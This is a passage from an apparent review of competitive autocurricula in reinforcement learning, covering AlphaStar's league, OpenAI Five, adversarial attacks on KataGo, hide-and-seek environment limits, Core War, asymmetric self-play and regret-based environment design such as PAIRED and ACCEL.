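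| Main exploiter | 3 | current main agents, plus their earlier versions if it wins under 20% of games | restarts from the imitation network |
| League exploiter | 6 | all saved players | restarts with 25% probability |

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the main agents. If they have stopped defending against early air attacks, for example, an exploiter that discovers this may win with a plan that any prepared opponent would defeat. The league saves a copy of the exploiter once it beats all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or when its time runs out. The main agents then keep playing against the copy until they learn to defend against it, while the exploiter restarts and may find a different weakness. League exploiters do the same against the whole league, so they can find strategies that no saved player can beat.

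Training lasted 44 days, used 32 specialised processors per agent and created almost 900 players. Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, so three quarters of the processors trained agents whose only purpose was to improve the other three agents.

### What the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller set-up with one map and one race. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. On the scale they used, the total gain of 284 points means winning about 76 per cent of games against the original main agents. The larger leagues also trained more agents, so some of the gain may come from extra computing power.

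A comparison of opponent-selection methods, run without exploiters, measures strength and forgetting separately. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against the past |
|---|---|---|
| all past versions, evenly mixed | 1143 | 69% |
| past versions, prioritised | 1273 | 70% |
| current versions only | 1519 | 46% |
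| half current, half prioritised past | 1540 | 71% |

Agents that played only current opponents became almost as strong as those that played both current and past opponents, but they typically lost to at least one past version more often than not. Agents that played only past opponents forgot less but improved much more slowly. Agents that played both improved quickly and also forgot less.

The human recordings made a much larger difference than the exploiters or the choice of opponents. Agents trained without the recordings reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" program. They might have improved with longer training, but competition did not bring them close to competent play within this training budget.

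In the full league, the main agents seem to have progressed with little circling. Among the Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors loops that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 that contained only main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, which explains part of this gap. If a quarter of the saved players were main agents, about one group of three in 64 would contain only main agents. Only about one loop in 15,000 did, so main agents formed far fewer loops than their numbers would predict.

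The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the game's European server and reached Grandmaster, its top division, with all three races. The imitation networks alone had ranked above 84 per cent. The final agents played only 30 games per race under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure whether people could learn to exploit the agents through repeated play.

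### OpenAI Five

OpenAI reached a similar level in another video game, Dota 2, without exploiters. Two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base in games that last about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program in which copies of one network controlled all five heroes on a team. It played 80 per cent of its training games against its current version and 20 per cent against past versions.

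Each past version $i$ had a score $q_i$, and the chance $p_i$ of choosing it was proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Whenever the current version beat it, the score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that some opponents play less often. On average, the score therefore falls at a rate that depends only on how often the opponent loses. Opponents that the program always beats fade away, as in AlphaStar's prioritised rule.

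Training ran for ten months, during which the game's publisher released new versions and the team kept adding features. Starting again after each change would have taken too long, so about every two weeks the team performed what it called "surgery", transferring the trained weights into a modified network that played as well as the old one. Afterwards, the team trained a new agent from scratch in the final version of the game. This took two months and a fifth of the computing power, and the new agent won more than 98 per cent of games against the original. Adding features gradually therefore can't have been a necessary curriculum.

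In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost four of its five games against professional teams. From October it won all twelve of its listed games against professionals, including two against the world champions, OG, in April 2019. The public then played 7,257 games against it over four days and won 42. OpenAI's win rate of 99.4 per cent counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those, it is 99.0 per cent, which may be slightly too low because people often quit when they were losing.

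The reasons this simpler scheme sufficed are partly guesswork, because Berner and colleagues set many details of the system without full comparisons. One possible reason is that the program met many different situations even when its current version played itself. The heroes changed from game to game, and the 17 that the program could play allow about 4.9 million pairings of two teams if no hero appears twice. The training system also varied the items that heroes bought. A StarCraft agent, by contrast, has to choose its army itself and may settle on one plan. OpenAI Five also received rewards for gold, kills and damaged buildings, so it had more guidance than AlphaStar got from wins and losses.

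The AlphaStar comparison suggests another reason. Self-play against current versions was enough to produce strong AlphaStar agents too, and playing past opponents mainly helped them forget less. OpenAI Five may have gained much of this benefit from the 20 per cent of its games played against past versions. A few professional matches are also a much better test of average strength than of rare weaknesses. The public games tested for those weaknesses better, and 29 teams beat OpenAI Five, some more than once.

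### Holes in a superhuman Go program

Go is a harder test because researchers have trained programs specifically to find a superhuman player's weaknesses. KataGo is a strong public Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it, as Gleave and colleagues had done with simulated wrestlers. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

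The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. A simple rule against premature passing stopped that adversary completely, so the researchers trained another against the repaired program. The second adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often one move before.

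The ring attack won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. The attack still won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help.

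Self-play probably failed to expose this weakness because both copies of KataGo shared it, so neither exploited it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also suspect self-play. They tested whether the type of network was responsible by replacing KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but the ring attack still worked.

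KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by starting a small fraction of training games from positions that contained rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a repaired version, but further training made the adversary effective again. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other.

| Defence | Best reported ring attack | Positions KataGo examined per move |
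|---|---|---|
| none (2022) | 97% | 4,096 |
| training on ring positions (May 2023) | 47% | 4,096 |
| more of the same (December 2023) | 65% | 4,096 |
| more of the same (May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

An unrelated attack also beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, then could not make the expected recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

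The nine-round experiment separates circling from weakness. The final version of KataGo beat all eight earlier adversaries, so it would have passed the test of playing old opponents. Yet a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of its computing power, beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move. (At 4,096, the same adversary won only 4 per cent.)

This is only a partial test of a league. Each adversary in the nine rounds started from its predecessor, while AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted after every saved copy. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, which limited the number of rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest that methods such as PSRO might discover ring attacks and train the program to resist them. Applying the same attack to a Go program trained in a league would be a direct test.

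Such weaknesses also appear in games other than Go. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used an automated search to find situations in simulated football where TiZero, a strong program, plays poorly.

### Is a league still an autocurriculum?

AlphaStar's designers decided much more than the rules of the game, including the three roles, the mix of opponents, the 70 per cent threshold and the chance of a restart. They did not decide which weakness an exploiter would find or how the main agents would respond. Because the challenges still came from learners adapting to one another, the league meets Leibo and colleagues' definition of an autocurriculum, even though its designers controlled which challenges the learners met and how often.

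Every exploiter started from a network trained to imitate human players, and main exploiters returned to that network after each saved copy. Some of the strategies they used against the main agents may have been human strategies that the main agents had neglected. The league would still have kept the main agents from forgetting those strategies, but that is different from inventing a new one, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they learned to surf. Comparing the exploiters' winning strategies with the 971,000 recorded human games would show how many were new.

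## Does the environment set a ceiling on what competition can produce?

A league keeps old challenges in play, and its exploiters can find challenges that ordinary self-play misses, but neither adds anything to the game. If the game contains only so many useful strategies, even the best training method will eventually run out of them. The argument for such a ceiling has three premises:

1. Agents can build strategies only out of the actions and objects in their environment.
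2. Those actions and objects allow only finitely many distinct, useful strategies.
3. Competition among finitely many strategies must end in an equilibrium or a cycle.

### Does the argument hold?

The first premise is true but not very informative, because nobody knows in advance what a set of actions and objects allows. Box surfing, for example, needed only a ramp, a box and the ability to move and grab, all of which OpenAI's researchers had supplied. Other players are also part of an agent's environment. Adding a second player to the one-player version of Go that Leibo and colleagues describe raises the ceiling without changing the board.

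A counting argument supports the third premise. Suppose one side has $n$ strategies and the other has $m$, and a fixed rule determines each round's pair of strategies from the previous pair. There are only $nm$ pairs, so some pair must recur within $nm$ rounds, and the sequence repeats from then on. If both sides always switch to a best response and the pair stops changing, that pair is an equilibrium. A league can avoid exact repetition because its next step depends on all the players it has saved, but it still cannot find more than $n+m$ strategies. The premise omits the possibility that a real learner fails to find its best response and stalls before reaching either an equilibrium or a cycle.

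The second premise is the most problematic. Go is finite because each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, which allows at most $3^{361}$ arrangements, or about $10^{172}$. A computer that had examined a billion billion arrangements per second since the Big Bang would have covered about $4 \times 10^{35}$, so a ceiling that high has no practical effect. Leibo and colleagues think that self-play can keep finding innovations in games with a "huge but still finite" set of strategies. Their examples include AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that rediscovered several standard human sequences of moves and later dropped some of them for new variations.

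Competition that ends in a cycle need not be limited in practice either, because the signalling loop that Czarnecki and colleagues constructed in Go is far too long for any learner to complete. But a learner could move through that loop for ever without getting better at Go, so strategies have to be useful as well as numerous and distinct.

Hide-and-seek has an enormous number of possible policies, yet people recognise only six phases in it. Two forts that differ by a centimetre come from different policies but present the seekers with the same problem. An autocurriculum depends on how many strategies force the other side to learn something new. That number could be small even in a world with countless policies, and there is no general way to calculate it in advance.

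### Taking away the walls

The most direct evidence comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, in which Baker and colleagues reduced the arena's variety step by step and counted the phases of strategy that emerged.

| Players per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
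| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Walls made the largest difference. With random walls, all six phases appeared even when each team had one player and the boxes never varied. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four phases, while one-player teams reached only two.

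The last column doesn't necessarily list ceilings, because removing the walls didn't remove any boxes, ramps or actions. Surfing needs a ramp, a loose box and a fort to attack, and the arena where agents stopped at four phases had all three. Those agents trained in mixed teams, which included some games with one hider and one seeker. Agents trained only on one-against-one games never got past two phases. If the agents from the mixed teams build forts in one-against-one games, then forts were possible there and the agents trained only on those games failed to find them. Baker and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They describe tool use as a difficult exploration problem and think that varied arenas make it easier to discover.

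The one-room arena is more likely to set a real ceiling. Once the hiders have taken the only ramp into the room and locked the two boxes in the doorways, the seekers outside have no objects to use, and the hiders earn the highest possible reward. Neither side can then increase its reward unless the seekers find a flaw in the simulated physics that lets them through a wall. This possibility is hard to rule out, because hiders in the larger arena learned to push ramps through walls.

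For the full arena, Baker and colleagues call the set of strategies "inherently bounded" and say it will probably not go beyond the six phases. The first claim is safe, but the second is a forecast by researchers who had wrongly expected the fourth phase to be the last. They have a better reason this time, because hiders that lock every object leave the seekers as helpless as those outside the single room. But small teams often run out of time before locking everything, and either side might still find a better way to use the boxes left loose.

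### Adding food

Changing the reward can make different strategies useful in the same environment. Baker and colleagues tested this by placing five food pellets near the centre of the arena. Hiders earned extra reward for being close to food they could see, but only while the whole team was hidden. They learned to build their forts around the food, and the first four phases appeared again. Food consumption fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders built forts, levelled off when the seekers used ramps, and rose again when the hiders defended against the ramps.

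In another version, three hiders had eight long boxes in an arena without outer walls. A single pellet disappeared when a hider ate it, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. A small fort was no longer enough because the next pellet might land outside it.

| Side of the food square, as a share of the arena's side | Share of the floor | What the hiders learned | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
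| 1/6 | 2.8% | a fort around the whole square | 15 billion |
| 1/5 | 4% | a fort around the whole square | 45 billion |
| 1/4 | 6.3% | a small fort, ignoring the food | – |

Geometry helps explain the last row. If the arena has side $L$, a closed wall around a square of side $L/4$ must be at least $L$ long, so each of the eight boxes would have to cover $L/8$ on average. For a square of side $L/5$, each would have to cover only $L/10$. If the boxes are long enough for the smaller square but too short for the larger one, the larger fort was impossible and the hiders had reached a real ceiling. If they are long enough for both, either the hiders failed to discover the larger fort or building it wasn't worth the time. Nobody can tell which explanation is right by watching the agents play, but measuring the boxes would rule one out.

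The geometry also helps explain why the hiders in the food-protection game walled in the seekers instead of the food. The food lay in a square with sides two-thirds as long as the arena's, so a wall around all of it would be about 2.7 times as long as one side of the arena. The hiders had seven boxes and needed only two to trap the seekers in a corner. The researchers knew these numbers and still expected a large fort, which is another reason to distrust lists of the strategies a game allows.

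Computing power and the learning method can also stop progress early. In the main arena, with the same objects and rewards, agents trained with small batches or with a critic that lacked the full state never reached the fourth phase.

### A world with more to do

In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built a world meant to allow more strategies than earlier test games. They modelled it on massively multiplayer online games, in which large numbers of people share one lasting world. Agents move around a map of tiles and lose one unit of food and one of water per step. Stepping on a forest tile restores some food but leaves the tile bare for an average of 40 steps. Agents can also attack one another in three ways. One attack kills in a single blow but only at close range, another does less damage from further away, and the weakest freezes its target for two steps. The only reward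 is one point for each step an agent stays alive.

A single agent survives easily, but food runs short when many agents compete for it. Suarez and colleagues trained groups with at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents at a time, then put the groups together in pairs. Agents from the larger group always survived longer. The larger groups also contained more species (sets of agents with their own network), so the researchers tested the two factors separately on a fixed map. Adding agents led them to explore more of the map, while adding species led the species to spread out into different regions. When the map varied, groups of all sizes explored well, but the smaller ones still learned policies that failed under stronger competition.

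The same world can therefore produce more skilled agents when it contains more rivals. Suarez and colleagues conclude that competition is a "curriculum magnifier" and can produce interesting behaviour only if the environment supports it. Their experiments support the first claim, but for the second they rely mostly on analogies, such as the greater variety of life in jungles than in deserts. They don't describe a series of strategies and counter-strategies like the one in hide-and-seek, so a richer world did not automatically produce a longer autocurriculum.

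An agent rewarded only for survival has little reason to learn anything that does not help it live longer. *Neural MMO 2.0* (2023) introduced tasks that researchers can assign to individual agents or teams, so they can change the goal without changing the world. Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, report how well entrants did in this version, which also has weapons, professions and a market. Each entry could use the equivalent of eight hours on one data-centre graphics card and was tested on 63 mostly hard tasks.

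The best entry completed 17 per cent of its tasks when it controlled all 128 agents and 25 per cent when it shared the world with eight other entries, most of them weaker. Strong rivals evidently made the tasks harder, so more competition does not always help agents accomplish more.

The designers wrote these tasks to cover what the world offers, such as using every kind of item and making money in the market. The low scores therefore suggest the learners fell well short of what the world allows, though some tasks may be impossible in some games. One of the two winning teams tried larger networks without much benefit and thought the problem was that hard tasks rarely gave rewards. It found a bonus for causing new kinds of events helpful, while the other winning team dropped the same bonus as not very useful. The learners trained for only eight hours, so it's unclear whether better rewards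 or more computing would have helped most.

### Programs that fight over memory

Core War, a programming game from 1984, offers a much larger set of strategies. Players write short programs, called warriors, that share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code and its own. It wins by making its opponent execute an instruction that ends the opponent's process. Some warriors scatter these instructions through memory, some copy themselves, and some search for their opponent before attacking.

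Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. The model itself did not learn. Each run began with one warrior, and in every round an evolutionary search looked for a new warrior that did well against the earlier ones. The search sorted candidates by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best in each category. This preserved unusual programs that might lead to something better. In a battle of $N$ warriors lasting $T$ steps, warrior $i$ scored

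$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\,\frac{A_\tau^i}{\sum_j A_\tau^j},$$

where $A_\tau^i$ is 1 if it is still alive at step $\tau$ and 0 if not. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, the survivor scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5, so killing an opponent early pays more than merely outlasting it.

For comparison, the researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Of these programs, 96 per cent lost to or drew with at least one of these specialists, but a typical specialist beat or drew with only 28 per cent. In the main experiment, which had 96 runs of several rounds each, the warriors became steadily more general, meaning they beat or drew with a larger share of 317 human programs. One of the best beat 80 per cent. Evolving each warrior against as many as ten earlier ones, instead of only the latest, reduced rock-paper-scissors loops by 77 per cent.

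Warriors from separate runs also came to perform more alike against the human programs, although their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. Kumar and colleagues compare it to the independent evolution of eyes in different animals. Change within each run also slowed, partly because the method adds one opponent per round. The latest opponent is one of two in the second round but one of ten in the tenth, so each new warrior alters the problem less.

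Core War is often called Turing-complete, meaning that its instructions could carry out any computation if memory were unlimited. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it could in principle support an open-ended arms race. In their experiments, though, the competing programs, called warriors, had at most 100 instructions, 8,000 memory cells and 80,000 steps. The second premise therefore still holds, but it has about as little practical effect as in Go, because the instruction set allows roughly $10^{1166}$ programs of 100 lines, although most of them are useless.

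If the runs are converging on one general way of fighting, the number of useful strategies may be small even in a world this large. But the apparent convergence could also come from how behaviour is measured or from the language model. The measure of behaviour is a list of these scores against human programs, so two warriors that kill the same opponents at about the same speed look alike however differently they fight. No score in a one-on-one battle can exceed 2, so the runs may also look more alike simply because their warriors win more. All the runs used the same language model, which may tend to suggest the same few ideas. Larger models gave no significant improvement in early tests, but a different way of proposing changes might. Repeating the runs with random mutations and judging the results against stronger opponents would test both explanations.

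### A ceiling or a stall?

A run that produces nothing new may have exhausted the game, or the learner may be unable to find what remains. Game theory provides a measure that distinguishes the two. Let $u(s,h)$ be the average reward of seekers with strategy $s$ against hiders with strategy $h$. The distance from equilibrium is

$$\max_{s'} u(s',h) - \min_{h'} u(s,h').$$

The best possible seekers would earn one reward against the current hiders, and the current seekers would earn another against the best possible hiders. The difference between these rewards is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

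In a small game, researchers can calculate both terms exactly, but in hide-and-seek they can only search for better strategies. Finding a successful attack proves that the distance is greater than zero. A failed search doesn't prove that it is zero, because the search may have missed an attack that works. The ring attack on KataGo showed that a superhuman Go program was still far from perfect play. Proving that no better strategies remain in a game as complex as Go is much harder.

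A good experiment would change the learner and the world separately. Researchers would first freeze the hiders from the sixth phase and train new seekers against them with more computing power and different algorithms. Some games could start with a seeker already on top of a box, and people could control the seekers in others. Researchers should also run the same search against the hiders from the fourth phase, since surfing is known to work against them. If the search doesn't discover surfing there, its failure against the later hiders means very little.

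The researchers would then go back to the original learner, with the same network, computing power and reward, and add a new kind of movable object to the arena.

| Result of the stronger search in the old arena | New phases after adding an object | No new phases after adding an object |
|---|---|---|
| finds a better strategy | the old arena was not exhausted, and the new object opened an easier path | the learner was the limit |
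| finds nothing | the old arena was probably the limit | undecided |

It is hard to change the environment while keeping the learner fixed. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, let simulated creatures evolve without any reward on maps of different sizes. Creatures that gathered enough resources could produce offspring with slightly altered networks. Some behaviour, such as long journeys inland for food, emerged more reliably on large maps. But the researchers increased the starting population in proportion to the area, so the largest map began with 256 times as many creatures as the smallest. Evolution could therefore try far more mutations at once on the larger maps, which made it a stronger learner. Running many small maps side by side, with the same total population as a large map and occasional migration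 between them, would help separate the effect of the larger world from that of the stronger learner.

Adding objects by hand also brings back the "problem problem", because people have to design each extension. Some researchers have therefore trained a second learner to build the environments.

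## Can one competitor build the other's challenges?

When a learner builds the challenges, a proposer sets tasks or builds levels, and a solver tries to complete them. The two still compete, but they no longer play the same game. Training depends heavily on how the designers reward the proposer. If it earns reward whenever the solver fails, its easiest option is to set impossible tasks.

### Alice acts and Bob undoes it

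In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) avoided impossible tasks by making the proposer carry out each task itself. Two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same body. Alice, the proposer, acts and then stops. In one version, Bob must then return the world to its starting state. In the other, the simulator resets the world and Bob must reach the state where Alice stopped. The first version requires actions to be reversible, or nearly so, and the second requires a world that researchers can reset.

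If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\ t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B,$$

where $\gamma$ only sets the scale. The two share a limit of $t_{\max}$ steps, and if Bob runs out of time, $t_B$ counts as $t_{\max} - t_A$.

Suppose the limit is 80 steps and $\gamma$ is 1. When Bob fails, Alice earns $80 - 2t_A$, which is 60 for a task that took Alice 10 steps and 20 for one that took 30. If Bob completes the 10-step task in 12 steps, Alice earns 2. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob cannot complete, which tends to be just beyond what Bob can do. Once Bob learns that task, Alice earns little from it and has to find another.

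Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested this in a small maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door. Alice at first touched nothing, then learned to set tasks with one object, and later with two and three. A randomly moving policy in Alice's place never used more than one object per task. In a simplified StarCraft task about gathering minerals and producing soldiers, with no enemies, Bob learned faster and reached a higher final score by practicing against Alice than with a count-based exploration bonus. However, the researchers didn't count the games between Alice and Bob toward training time, so the learning curves leave them out. In one experiment with a swimming worm, those games made up three quarters of the training steps.

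Sukhbaatar and colleagues also proved that in a simple world, Alice and Bob can be in equilibrium only if Bob knows the quickest way from any state to any other. If Alice could earn reward from a task, Bob would be taking longer than necessary and could improve. If Bob were slow at a task that Alice never set, Alice could earn reward by setting it. This last step assumes that Alice would discover the neglected task. A learner that improves in small steps may not. In the swimming worm experiment, Alice developed a favourite direction and so mostly taught Bob to swim that way. Sukhbaatar's team suggests training several Alices and encouraging them to differ.

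### Goals for a robot arm

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea at OpenAI to train a simulated robot arm. Alice moves objects on a table for 100 steps, or 250 in the larger experiment, and the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the original arrangement and must get every object within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target. Alice earns 1 point for a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails, but loses 3 if an object ends up outside the area the robot can reach and its camera can see. Bob earns 1 point per object in place and 5 for completing the goal. An episode has up to five goals, and in a fifth of games each side plays a past version of the other.

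The researchers tested Bob on hand-designed tasks that they had left out of training, such as flipping and stacking blocks. Bob learned all four block tasks. Policies that trained directly on those tasks did much worse, even with hand-designed curricula. With one curriculum, which gradually moved the goals further away, the policy learned to push and flip a single block. With another, which gradually introduced more lifting and stacking, it learned nothing, and with a combination of the two, it never learned to lift or stack.

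Competition alone did not produce this result, because Bob also learned from demonstrations. Whenever Bob failed, the training method taught it to imitate the moves Alice had used to reach the goal. Without this imitation, Bob failed every test task, so self-play alone did worse than the curriculum that taught pushing and flipping. The hand-designed curricula included no demonstrations. Adding some from another source would show how much of the advantage came from Alice's choice of goals.

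Plappert and colleagues also had each saved version of Alice set goals for each saved version of Bob, a comparison that the hide-and-seek researchers left out. With two blocks, later Alices set harder goals, and later Bobs solved more of the goals that any given Alice set. This is good evidence that both were improving rather than repeating earlier strategies. Alice also found goals that weren't in the researchers' tests, such as a tower that the arm had to keep steady with one of its joints.

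In a larger experiment with up to ten objects of varied shapes, a single policy learned to set a table and solve simple puzzles with objects it had never encountered. It still had difficulty catching rolling balls and stacking more than three blocks. All of this was in simulation, because it would be hard to reset a real table exactly for Bob.

### Why a hostile builder makes impossible mazes

Alice can only propose tasks that its own body can do in a given world. A builder that places walls has more freedom, but its mazes may be impossible to solve. Suppose a solver earns up to 1 for reaching the goal of a maze and 0 for failing, and the builder earns the negative of the solver's return. The builder's best move is to wall off the goal. The solver then earns 0 whatever it does, so, like the seekers outside a sealed fort, it has nothing to learn from.

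Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed to reward the builder for the solver's regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the solver gets. If $U(\pi,\theta)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level, then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta).$$

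On an impossible level, even the best policy gets a return of 0, so the regret is 0. The best policy is usually unknown, so the PAIRED method trains a second solver, the antagonist, alongside the first, the protagonist, and uses the antagonist's return instead. The builder and the antagonist are rewarded with the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist is trained to reduce that difference.

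| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Reward for a hostile builder | Reward for a regret builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| learnable | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

Unlike the hostile builder, the regret builder earns more from a learnable maze than from an impossible one. If quicker solutions earn more, regret is also higher for the easier mazes among those that the protagonist fails. For example, if the antagonist earns 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one, and the protagonist earns nothing in either, the builder earns more from the short maze.

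Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED against a hostile builder and against randomly placed walls. Only PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer routes as training went on. They then tested the solvers on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

| Test maze | PAIRED | Hostile builder | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

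Five runs are too few to measure these rates precisely, and even the PAIRED solvers failed most attempts. But the ranking fits the mechanism, and a second experiment showed the same problem with a hostile adversary. In that experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers stopped limiting how strong those forces could grow, the hostile adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while the PAIRED adversary left the task possible.

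### Changing levels instead of training a builder

PAIRED's builder is hard to train because it places the solver, the goal and the walls one at a time and gets feedback on the maze only after both solvers have tried it. Other methods make small changes to existing levels and keep the useful variants.

POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019, grows a collection of terrains for a two-legged walker. It tests walkers on new terrains, discards terrains where the scores fall outside hand-chosen limits, and sometimes moves a walker from one terrain to another. This produced a series of difficult terrains and walkers that could cross them, without relying on a single builder. Dennis and colleagues object that testing every walker on every new terrain wastes a lot of computation. They also point out that the POET studies did not test whether the walkers could handle terrains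 outside the collection. Their own comparison included a rough substitute for POET, with populations of solvers and hostile builders. Its solvers learned to complete mazes no more complex than those completed by solvers trained on random walls. This is little evidence about POET itself, because the substitute lacked POET's limits on difficulty.

ACCEL (Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2022) combines mutation with regret. It keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret, makes small random changes to them, and adds the changed levels that also score highly. Levels can become complex over many small edits, without a builder having to learn to design a whole level from scratch. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* that ACCEL helped speed up the training of simulated self-driving cars.

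A level's difficulty can also depend on the opponent. Samvelyan developed MAESTRO for two-player games. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, stores the levels where the learner's estimated regret against that opponent is high. In laser tag and car racing, the hardest opponent on average and the hardest level on average did not always make the hardest pair. During training, the laser tag levels gained walls and the racing tracks gained sharp bends.

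### What the equilibrium guarantee requires

PAIRED comes with a proof that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if the learners reach an equilibrium in which the builder and antagonist jointly play a best response. To see why this is desirable, suppose that every success earns between 0.6 and 1, every failure earns 0, and some policy solves every solvable maze. That policy is never more than 0.4 behind the best one for a given maze. A policy that fails a solvable maze is at least 0.6 behind on that maze, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

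If the reward for a slow success could be as low as 0.2, failing a very long maze might produce a regret of only 0.2, while taking a slow route through a short maze might produce a regret of 0.5. A policy could then reduce its worst-case regret by giving up on long mazes.

The proof also doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium it describes. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also makes the guarantee conditional on an equilibrium. In practice, the builder may stall much earlier. If the antagonist and the protagonist both fail at mazes with long detours, both earn 0. PAIRED scores these mazes as if they were impossible, so the builder gets no reward for making more of them.

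Even a builder that maximized the true regret could get stuck. Suppose two mazes look identical up to a junction, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the solver has time to try only one side. The best policy for each maze scores 1, but a solver that cannot tell the mazes apart averages at most 0.5. The builder can therefore get a regret of 0.5 from this pair forever, and it would never build a maze where the regret is 0.4 but the solver could learn to reduce it to zero.

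### Is regret better than a simple success rate?

Methods without an antagonist have to estimate regret another way. ACCEL uses the positive value loss, which measures how far results exceeded the critic's predictions. Another estimate compares the critic's prediction with the solver's highest return so far on that level. Training a near-perfect solver for every level would give a more accurate estimate but take a lot of compute.

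*No Regrets* (2024) challenged these estimates with a much simpler measure. If a solver completes a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is

$$p(1-p).$$

Learnability is 0.25 for a level that the solver completes half the time, 0.09 for one it completes 90 per cent of the time, and zero for one it always or never completes. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) reports that the 2024 study found that the two common estimates of regret correlate poorly with learnability, and that choosing levels by learnability often worked better. The method runs the solver on a large batch of random levels, scores the levels, and trains the solver on a mixture of the best-scoring levels and random ones. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates research problems in machine learning, uses this method as its starting point for level design.

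The poor correlation alone would not settle the matter, because regret and learnability are supposed to measure different things. A solvable level that the solver never completes can have the highest possible regret, but its learnability is zero. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that the method therefore neglects hard levels the solver could still learn. Learnability also doesn't help with the two identical-looking mazes. A solver that picks a side at random completes each maze half the time, so both keep the maximum score of 0.25.

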